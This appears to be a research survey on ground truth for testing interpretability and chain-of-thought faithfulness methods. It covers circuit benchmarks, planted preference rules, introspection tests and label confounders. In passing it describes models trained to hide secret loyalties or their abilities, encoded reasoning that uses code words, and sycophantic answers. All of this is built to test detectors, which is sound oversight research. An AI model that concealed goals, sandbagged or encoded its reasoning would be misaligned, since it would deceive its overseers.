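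A method can also have an AUROC near 0.95 and still choose many wrong connections. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, a method might rank 8 of the 15 at the top, then 28 wrong connections, then the other 7 right ones. Its AUROC is 0.947, because the remaining 219 wrong connections rank below all the right ones. But a researcher who keeps the 15 highest-ranked connections gets 7 wrong ones and misses 7 right ones. Tan and colleagues found very similar results when they limited Graph Circuit Learning to circuits no larger than the true one. A median of 53% of the connections it chose were correct, and it found 46% of the true ones. ACDC did better, with 71% and 56%.

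### Grading explanations of a circuit

The same models can be used to test whether an explanation correctly describes what each component does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used the original programs to label 163 components in 84 InterpBench models. They then gave the circuits and some example inputs and outputs to language model agents, which acted as outside investigators and had to work out what each component does. An agent had to observe each component, propose an explanation and test it with an intervention.

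Each component had one of five role labels, such as "indicator" for the MLP block that detects x's in the fraction model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right label 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Written descriptions were harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average score, 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also identified the overall task in 83% of models. The agents' proposals usually fitted their observations, and more of the failures came from the tests that followed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

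Khan and colleagues also let Claude Code, a general coding agent, investigate 31 of the models without a prescribed procedure. It identified the task in 77% of cases, as often as the structured agent did, although it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Because an agent may be able to guess the task from the inputs and outputs, a correct description of the task is weak evidence that it has understood the circuit, and its descriptions of individual components are a better test.

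Khan and colleagues also tried the structured agents on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. They had to write the reference descriptions themselves, based on their own interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the InterpBench models, got only one right. It often described a component as causing the answer because the component's activity matched the answer, even when interventions showed that the component had little effect.

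## Training a language model to follow a known decision rule

InterpBench's networks have known circuits but can't explain themselves in words. Researchers can instead train a language model to choose by a *planted rule*, a decision rule that they picked, then ask the model how it chooses and compare its report with the rule.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth always chooses between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in a choice differ in the same five attributes every time. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. An option's score is

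weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

with the attributes put on a common scale, and the character picks the option with the higher score. The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The training examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights.

### How choices reveal weights

Suppose a buyer weights light at −40, noise at +80 and size at +20, with each attribute scored from 0 to 1. This buyer likes noisy flats and dislikes bright ones. The first three columns of the table give flat A's score on each attribute minus flat B's.

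| Light | Noise | Size | A's lead | Choice | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −20 | B | Light counts against a flat |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +40 | A | Noise counts in its favour |
| 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +10 | A | Size counts in its favour |
| +0.8 | +0.3 | 0 | −8 | B | Light matters more than 0.38 times as much as noise |
| +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | +8 | A | Light matters less than 0.63 times as much as noise |
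| +0.4 | 0 | +0.7 | −2 | B | Size matters less than 0.57 times as much as light |
| +0.4 | 0 | +0.9 | +2 | A | Size matters more than 0.44 times as much as light |

Both true ratios are 0.5, and more pairs would narrow the ranges. Perfectly consistent choices can't reveal the absolute size of the weights, because a buyer with weights of −20, +40 and +10 would choose the same flats.

In the real experiment all five attributes varied at once, and a model may not choose consistently. Plunkett and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which finds the weights *b* that best predict the choices from the differences *d* between the options:

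probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b*₁*d*₁ + … + *b*₅*d*₅))

The researchers had each model make 50 new choices per character. The weights recovered from these choices correlated with the planted ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the rules. They scored the models' reports against the recovered weights, since those were the ones the models actually used.

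The regression weights describe how much each attribute influences a choice, but not the steps behind it. A model might add up five weighted values, or compare the attributes one at a time, starting with the most important. Regression would produce weights in either case, so researchers can use it to check a claim like "noise mattered most to me", but not a step-by-step account of the decision.

### Why the weights are random

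Someone who knew nothing about the buyer would probably guess that light and size are good and noise is bad, and would be wrong about light and noise. If the researchers had trained the model on ordinary preferences, it could have reported them accurately just by describing what most people want. Because the weights were random, someone guessing from common sense would get the direction of each weight right only half the time, and all five right for about one character in 32.

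Common sense could still help a model report its weights if fine-tuning had left some of its old preferences in place. To check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models before fine-tuning to report weights for the same choices. These models' reports had correlations of only .10 and −.01 with the weights that the fine-tuned models used.

The fine-tuned models gave their reports in a separate context, without seeing their earlier choices. Each prompt showed two options and asked only for five numbers between −100 and 100, not for a choice. Averaged over ten such prompts, the reports had a correlation of .54 with the recovered weights for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports contain some information about how the models choose, but they account for only 25% to 29% of the variance in the weights, so a user couldn't rely on one report to explain a particular decision.

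### Training models to report more accurately

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to .80, the best result the researchers know of for people. They used the planted weights as the correct answers in training, although the recovered weights would have been more accurate. With the recovered weights, a model could have improved just by learning to report where common sense had shifted its choices away from the planted rule.

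The training also raised correlations for 100 new characters with no planted preferences, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence that the models could explain their ordinary decisions, because common sense could produce both the choices and the reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) suggests this explanation for Qwen3 models, whose reports were mostly better than chance before any training on preferences. The extra training may have taught GPT-4o to express a common-sense guess more accurately on the scale from −100 to 100.

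In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned almost 700 copies of a base model, giving each a known behaviour. In 98 of them, the behaviour was a simple decision rule, such as always buying the cheapest home. They removed explicit mentions of the rule from the responses used to train these copies. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that makes a fine-tuned copy describe its own behaviour.

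They tested the adapter on 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each model had been given one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and trained not to confess it. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, so the models' own reports were less reliable than the 59% suggests.

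The adapter also produced false reports. In two models that another team had trained to hide their abilities, 33% of responses described hiding abilities in some form, but so did 16% of responses from comparable models that weren't hiding any. Shenoy and colleagues could measure this false-alarm rate only because they knew how the models behaved.

### Recalling a fact or examining a process

A model can report its decision rule accurately without examining the decision. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal information that the input alone doesn't supply, and it must come from a representation of the model's own processing. They call Plunkett and colleagues' study the most carefully controlled positive result in the field and accept that it addresses the first condition well.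 But the study doesn't establish the second, because the model may be recalling a fact stored during fine-tuning, such as "Macbeth likes noisy flats".

Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility themselves. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Morris and Plunkett call the problem *causal bypassing*. It occurs when training changes the model's preference and separately changes its report, so the report is accurate without depending on the preference. They compare this to a person who has read that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly guess that they do this too, without noticing themselves do it.

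A recalled fact is as good as any other for scoring explanations if it is true, so the correlation of .54 remains valid. But if later training removed the model's preference for noisy flats and left the stored fact unchanged, the model would still report that preference.

### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and followed it through training. They never trained it to report its weights.

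| Point in training | Choices against planted weights | Reports against recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| Step 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

At step 1,000, the model mostly followed the planted rules but could hardly describe them. A model can therefore make choices that follow a set of preferences without being able to report those preferences accurately.

The delay didn't appear in every model. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, either the choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose well but never to report accurately. The reports of the 4B and 8B versions tended to be the opposite of the truth, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain. When they let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before it answered, its early reports were much better, though they tried this on only one training run.

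The model seems to report its preferences more accurately when they are stored in early layers. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained every layer. Training only late layers didn't help. They hypothesize that the model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough for later layers to put it into words.

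### Testing whether a report is grounded

Atkinson and colleagues call a report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. To test for this, they froze the weights of the two versions of Qwen3-32B in the table, then added a small adapter to each and trained it on the choices of one new character. This produced 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair learned from the same data and both chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported accurately.

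The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but it depended most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

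An intervention supported these estimates. The researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Models that reported inaccurately needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The test doesn't require anyone to understand the report, which could be in an unknown language. But it can't reliably classify individual models, because the two groups' scores overlap. If each group's scores followed a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads, the AUROC would be about 0.82.

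The comparison is also confounded, because all the accurate reporters were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. The score might therefore reflect some other effect of longer training. A further experiment avoided this problem by comparing 100 characters built on the earlier version alone, and found a correlation of only .20 between similarity and accurate reporting (95% confidence interval .01 to .38).

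High similarity is evidence against causal bypassing, since the same parts of the model affect both the choice and the report, but it doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' other objection. A model that stores "Macbeth likes noisy flats" in one place and uses it both to choose and to report will score highly without representing its own processing.

### Real changes and shams

A preference trained into a model persists across runs, so the model may be able to learn facts about it. To explain one particular answer, the model would need access to what happened while it computed that answer. Researchers can test for this access by changing the model's activations during a single run and asking the model whether anything changed.

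Researchers also need *sham* runs, in which they ask the same question but change nothing. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters on questions from twelve benchmarks. Mistral-7B reported a change in about 95% of the altered runs whose answers could be scored, but it also did so in about 90% of the sham runs, so the 95% figure is weak evidence that it detected the changes. Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change in either kind of run.

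Ferrara's largest experiment had 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs and gave an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Statistical tests put any advantage over chance below 0.0015. But all these pairs came from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison of all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, partly because some models often failed to answer in the required format. The combined result for the eight models was also at chance, but there is too little data on several of them to rule out a modest ability in each.

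The two models that Ferrara examined more closely contained the information needed to tell altered runs from shams. Probes did this with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B, and made no errors on 48 test cases when applied to later layers. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes. It correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, even though the changes were not in its training data. The test can therefore detect this ability in a model that has it, although the fine-tuning may have created a connection between activations and reports that the original model lacked.

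Even the original Qwen2.5-7B, which always answered that nothing had changed, stated lower confidence after a real change (0.62 on average) than after a sham (0.86). Its confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.65. The change may simply have disrupted the model enough to lower its confidence.

Some models do better when the change to their activations represents a concept. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to Claude's activations, and Claude sometimes reported an injected thought. Ferrara notes that the production models never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. Morris and Plunkett at first thought Lindsey's results ruled out causal bypassing, since a pattern such as the one for "all caps" has nothing to do with being injected. A reader objected that the pattern might make a model more likely to talk about the concept, and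 that answering "yes" would let it do so. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it answered "no", and got similar results.

In Singh and colleagues' version of the experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished injections from shams better than chance. The researchers then left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Both models often labeled this an injection too, and they couldn't separate the two cases even when the prompt offered both as answers. The models may have detected only that something was unusual, which a comparison with shams can't rule out because nothing unusual happens in a sham.

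### Chains of thought with a known fault

In the studies so far, researchers ask the model for a report separately from its decision. To test methods that examine a chain of thought, they need models whose written reasoning has a known fault. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think to make three kinds of these models in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*.

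The three tasks were making a string of 0s and 1s alternate with as few swaps as possible, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area of 1s in a grid. A similar model scored between 15% and 18% on these tasks without written reasoning and at least 92.5% with it. For each task and each fault, the researchers trained on 5,000 questions that came with a chain of thought and a correct answer.

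| Fault | How the researchers made it | Change to the chain that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | Put the answer in the prompt and trained on ordinary reasoning | Removing it doesn't affect the answer |
| Encoded reasoning | Replaced numbers and key words with code words | Paraphrasing it makes the answer less likely |
| Internalised reasoning | Replaced the reasoning with reasoning about a different task | Swapping in other irrelevant text doesn't affect the answer |

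A fourth model, trained on the original reasoning, served as a healthy comparison.

Liu and colleagues wanted to test three scores, one for each change in the table. The score for removing the chain, called *necessity*, is

(log *p* − log *q*) ÷ −(log *p* + log *q*)

where *p* is the probability of the answer after the chain of thought and *q* is its probability without one. If removing the chain lowers the probability from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91, and if the probability stays the same, it is 0. But a fall from 99.9% to 99% also scores 0.82, so a chain that hardly matters can look necessary when the model is very confident.

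On all three tasks, each score distinguished a model with the fault it was meant to detect from the healthy model. The signals developed at different speeds, and the one for encoded reasoning weakened late in training on the grid task.

But the tests were easier than they sound. When the researchers removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, they left the answer in the prompt, so the model could copy it. The internalised model had learned to answer after irrelevant text, and it was tested with more irrelevant text. Its prompt also told it to write about the other task. A model that developed one of these faults during ordinary training would not have such instructions in its prompt, so the fault could go undetected in the scores.

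Some of the labels may also be wrong. A model that has the answer in its prompt can still work through the problem and take its answer from the last step. Liu and colleagues found it hard to keep accuracy high in the encoded and internalised models. If an internalised model writes about dates and then gets the grid problem wrong, it may not have solved the problem internally.

The post-hoc model is probably the most useful of the three for testing detectors. A person could identify the other two from the code words or the irrelevant task in their chains, but the post-hoc model learned from the same reasoning as the healthy model, so their chains should look alike. Telling them apart from the text alone should therefore be hard, and a detector that succeeds may be relying on an accidental difference in style. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* creates a similar contrast without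 training, by instructing a model to justify a given answer.

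## Checking that the label is right

Ground-truth labels can be wrong. For example, the label "post-hoc reasoning" may be wrong for some of Liu and colleagues' chains of thought. Researchers who score explanations against a wrong label will mark some true explanations as false. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful explanations, and 30% of its labels are wrong at random. Even a perfect detector would then have an AUROC of only 0.70. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a detector that makes the same mistakes as the labels can score 1.0.

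### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the standards that interpretability researchers use. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

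They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that still gave the right answer to every input when the rest of the network was removed, then for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its steps. They accepted a match only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

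| What isn't unique | In the XOR network | In networks built to a design |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits give every right answer | Parts outside the intended circuit may also contribute |
| The reading of a circuit | 535.8 readings per circuit on average | One function can have several descriptions |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms tested fit | The planted program fits, but others may too |
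| The location of an algorithm | 159 placements for the two algorithms | Training can create a backup elsewhere |

Some of these explanations differ only in wording. Méloux and colleagues list the full results for another XOR network, where four of 56 candidate formulas fit. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "it is false that both or neither are 1". These two formulas assign opposite meanings to the same neurons, so they describe the same computation. The other two formulas are also rewordings of each other. Counting each pair once still leaves six of the 12 placements, and either of two neurons could be the one that detects "at least one input is 1".

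As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling after four gates. Training to a lower error did not solve the problem of multiple explanations either.

Méloux and colleagues trained their networks only to give right answers, so the last column of the table is based on how researchers build the other networks, not on this experiment. Compiled models are the least affected, because the compiler decides where each step happens and the unused parts do nothing. Even so, two descriptions of the same component can both be true. If the only possible tokens are a, b, c and x, a component that detects x also detects "none of a, b and c". In InterpBench, zero ablation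 suggested that components outside the circuit may still contribute. Researchers who train a decision rule into a language model don't know where any step happens.

A network's known design gives a researcher one true description of it, but a different explanation may also be true. A benchmark shouldn't count that explanation as false until an intervention contradicts it.

### Tests that reduce the number of candidates

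Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would leave only one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that it would not for a tiny network in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B are the same size, and each reproduces every answer. Interventions on single components rule out both and leave one candidate, the circuit that contains A and B. For example, if a researcher sets B to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A predicts 0.

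Interventions are convincing only if the researcher decides in advance which internal values stand for which step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any mapping between steps and internal values is allowed, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under mild conditions. In its experiments, even networks with random weights could be matched almost perfectly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that this result depends on leaving the mapping unconstrained. InterpBench avoids the problem because its researchers assign components to steps before training and swap each component's whole value. Anyone who fits a flexible mapping after training should run the same test on an untrained network, and distrust the test if that network passes.

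The choice of control matters too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons that seemed to help Qwen3-0.6B answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But the lead hardly changed when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and there is no evidence that it concerns any particular city. With only the zeroing results, a researcher might have concluded that the neurons hold the name of the capital.

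Yavuz also studied questions that take two steps. In one riddle, the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character made Qwen3-1.7B answer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough. Across three models, copying the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of those, either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to change it. "These 12 neurons carry the intermediate step" would be a poor label for such a model, because it implies that all 12 are necessary.

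Two different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for one task, copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Researchers should therefore test each circuit on the other circuit's inputs before they label two models, or two kinds of input, as involving different computations.

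### Routes that vary from run to run

Language models usually choose each token at random according to their predicted probabilities, so a model can take different routes on the same prompt. If it takes one route in 70% of runs, a researcher who labels the model from a single run will get its usual route wrong 30% of the time.

Repeating the run largely solves this. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks in 2026 for testing methods that analyse chains of thought. One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. To label a point in the reasoning, they had the model continue from it 50 times. They labelled the point "yes" if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and "no" if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded all other points.

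Suppose a researcher applies the same rule to a model with two routes, keeping an item only if at least 45 of 50 runs take the same route.

| Share of runs on the usual route | Wrong label from a single run | Chance that the item is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 62% |
| 95% | 5% | 96% |
| 99% | 1% | Over 99.9% |

The rule will almost never assign an item the wrong route, because it discards doubtful items. But if an item passes with exactly 45 of its 50 runs, the model could be taking the labelled route as little as 80% of the time. An explanation describes a single run, so the item's label may be wrong for the run being explained. If the answer to a diagnostic item shows which route that run took, the researcher should label the run by its answer and use the 50 repeats to estimate how often the model switches.

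Discarding mixed items also makes a benchmark easier than ordinary use, where the model may often switch routes. Researchers can report how many items they discarded, or keep the mixed items and label each one with the share of runs that took each route.

Repeated runs can't distinguish between paths that give the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably answer 95 to 36 + 59 in 50 out of 50 runs, and it combines two paths each time. To show that both paths contribute, we have to intervene on them one at a time.

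Labels based on hints need repeated runs both with and without the hint. In another of their tasks, Ivanova and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong, 50 times neutrally and 50 times after the user had stated an opinion. They labelled a response sycophantic if it agreed with the user, the model gave that answer in less than 15% of neutral runs on the same post, and the user's opinion raised that rate by more than 30 percentage points. If the rate rises from 14% to 45%, the model would probably have given the same answer anyway in about 14 of every 45 responses labelled sycophantic, so almost a third of these labels are wrong. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scores for this, but the adjustment can't identify the mislabelled responses.

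### Shortcuts in the data

Even when every label is right, a detector can score well for the wrong reason. Ivanova and colleagues propose four criteria for a good task:

- It is objective, so that someone who rebuilt the labels from scratch would get nearly the same ones.
- It is nontrivial, so that a language model can't already solve it by reading the chain of thought.
- It is tractable, so that a good enough method could succeed.
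- It is free of confounders, which are features that go along with the label but aren't what the task is meant to measure.

The second criterion reflects Ivanova and colleagues' aim of encouraging new methods. A benchmark that only compares existing detectors can include easy items. The third criterion is hard to confirm. In one task, methods had to tell whether a chain of thought led to the model's usual answer or a rarer one, and most did barely better than chance on new kinds of question. Ivanova and colleagues can't tell whether the methods are too weak or the information isn't there.

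Length is a confounder when the task is to predict whether the model will soon stop reasoning, because a long chain of thought is more likely to be near its end. Ivanova and colleagues grouped the test examples by length into 500-token bands and put equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples in each band. Some prompts also lead to "yes" more often than others, so the researchers made sure that the numbers of "yes" and "no" examples for each prompt differed by at most one. With these controls, probes trained on non-mathematical questions still had AUROCs above 0.90 on maths puzzles. GPT-5.2, which read the chains of thought, did worse than chance because it almost always predicted that the model was about to stop.

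Ivanova and colleagues also used a Stanford professor's opinion as a hint, and correctness was a confounder in their task. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, GPT-5.2 could detect its influence with an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model's answer was right. The team therefore used only hints that pointed to the right answer. But a model may reach that answer without the hint, so using only correct hints makes the labels less certain. Researchers have to decide which problem is worse for their purpose.

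Testing on a different kind of data exposes some shortcuts. The table gives scores for the hint task. Each score is the share of hint-following responses that a method flags, multiplied by the share of independent responses that it does not flag. A method that is right 80% of the time on each kind of response scores 0.64, random guessing scores 0.25, and always giving the same answer scores 0.

| Method | Same kind of question | New kind of question |
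|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reading the chain, without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe on internal activations | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The word-frequency classifier had probably learned some words that indicate hint-following only in the original questions. The attention probe did not have this problem, but its improvement may be due to chance because the new set had only 20 questions.

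This test won't catch a shortcut that works on both kinds of data. In the sycophancy task, Ivanova and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer, and found that it was generally less certain in the responses labelled sycophantic. A classifier that used only this uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.83 on a new kind of question, about as good as the best methods. A method that seems to detect sycophancy may therefore be detecting uncertainty. To find such shortcuts, researchers have to train a simple classifier on each suspicious feature alone. If that classifier does well, they can match the two groups on that feature, as Ivanova and colleagues did with length. Another feature to check is whether a sentence states the final answer, which distorted tests on school word problems.

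### Planted features that the model ignores

A model may find the right answer without using the feature that the designer planted to determine it. Researchers met this problem early in work on graph neural networks, which classify graphs (nodes joined by edges), such as molecules. In a typical benchmark, they generate random graphs and attach a small pattern to each, for example a five-node "house" (a square with a triangle on top) for one class and a ring of five nodes for the other. They then score an explanation method by whether it highlights the attached pattern.

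Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that the trained network may use only part of the pattern, or none of it. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes the pitfalls they identify. A network might answer "ring" whenever it doesn't find a house. An explanation that highlights the ring would then match the label but be false. A researcher could discover this rule by giving the network a graph with neither pattern.

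A network may also need only part of the pattern. In a benchmark that used house-shaped patterns, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that a triangle or a square alone predicted the label about as well as the whole house. A method that highlighted only the triangle would score lower, even if the network used nothing else. In other cases, a trivial method scores well, such as one that always highlights the nearest nodes. And if the network hasn't learned the task properly, an explanation method may score badly even when it describes the network correctly.

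Faber and colleagues also warn against checking a feature only by removing it. When a graph contains two patterns and either is enough for its class, removing one changes nothing, even though the network may use both. They designed three benchmarks to avoid these problems, and none of the methods they tested did well on all three.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a route that the designers of three common benchmarks had missed. A house has one more edge than a ring of five nodes, which raises a graph's average number of edges per node from 2 to 2.08. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from this average without recognising either shape. Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They then scored the explanations twice, first against the planted pattern and then against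 the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average. These are the AUROCs for one explanation method, integrated gradients:

| Network | Planted pattern | Nodes with many edges |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Echo State Network | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| Graph Isomorphism Network | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.893 | 0.958 |

The Graph Isomorphism Network and the Graph Echo State Network used different routes to the answer, so the method may have worked perfectly on both. When judged by the planted pattern, though, it seems to work much better on the Graph Isomorphism Network. Fontanesi and colleagues think the graph convolutional network used the planted pattern, but in this benchmark its explanations fit the edge count slightly better than the pattern.

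The argument is also partly circular, because it relies on explanation methods of questionable reliability to identify how each network reaches its answer. A diagnostic item would be more direct. A researcher could take a graph with a ring and add one edge elsewhere without creating a triangle or square. This would raise the average to 2.08, but the graph would still contain no house. A network that relies on the average should change its answer, while one that detects houses or parts of them should not.

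A network's own explanations can fail in the same way. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that graph networks designed to explain themselves can classify perfectly while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this.

A language model trained on a planted rule needs a check like the one Plunkett and colleagues made with new choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead checked the components of small transformers that they had trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Before using six of these models to test their method, they disabled parts of each one and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components.

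### A checklist for a new benchmark

A reviewer could ask the following questions:

1. Which rival routes did the designers list, and does every pair give different answers, or react differently to an intervention, on at least one item?
2. Did they confirm on new inputs that the model uses the planted rule or feature, with evidence beyond its accuracy?
3. Did they run each item many times, and do they report how many items they discarded?
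4. If a label depends on a hint, how often does the model give the same answer without it?
5. How well can a simple classifier predict the labels from length, prompt, correctness or uncertainty alone?
6. Does the written reasoning contain the answer in a place where the model could copy it?
7. If the label names a circuit, what happens when researchers swap the components outside it, separately and together, using values from other inputs?
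8. Did the designers fix the mapping between the algorithm and the network before testing it, and does an untrained network fail the same test?
9. Can an explanation that differs from the label still get full marks if interventions support it?
10. Do the detectors' scores hold up on a different kind of data, with enough separate questions to tell?

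## Whether results carry over to ordinary reasoning

So far, ground truth has come from artificial cases such as compiled programs, planted rules and hints. Results from these cases could be misleading about ordinary reasoning in three ways. A detector that catches artificial faults may miss ordinary ones. A method that fails on a small artificial network may work well on a large language model. And artificial faults may not resemble those that arise on their own. To check whether they do, researchers need chains of thought that nobody has tampered with and a way to label them.

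### Human labels for ordinary chains of thought

Shen, Wang and colleagues (*FaithCoT-Bench*, 2025) asked four language models 378 questions on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biology, and collected more than 1,000 chains of thought. Two experts independently labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the chains they couldn't agree on. Their final agreement was high (kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), as one would expect after discussion.

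The experts couldn't see how the models computed their answers, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipped steps (24%) and arguments that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others (20%).

One question asks what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, and correctly concludes that it never stood for anything. The experts labelled this chain unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But it's hard to see what the model overturned, since a Greek origin is a good reason to think a word isn't an abbreviation. Even an unexplained reversal in the text wouldn't show that the chain was unfaithful, because the model's computation might have reversed in the same way.

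These labels therefore record whether a chain of thought looks unfaithful to a careful reader, which is weaker evidence than ground truth. Shen and colleagues plan to investigate whether the visible signs of unfaithfulness match how the models actually reach their decisions.

### Unfaithful chains and wrong answers

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, from July 2026, used these labels to test automatic detectors. The version it analysed has 1,303 fully labelled chains.

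| Model's answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 233 (69%) led to wrong answers. Someone with an answer key could get an AUROC of about 0.70 by flagging every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful, without reading the reasoning. Of the methods tested, only GPT-4o-mini, which read and scored the chains, did better.

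| Detector | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the chain | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Counting steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o-mini and the experts both judged how the text reads, so its lead over the other detectors may come partly from sharing the experts' standards. On wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful chains are, none of the other detectors was detectably better than chance.

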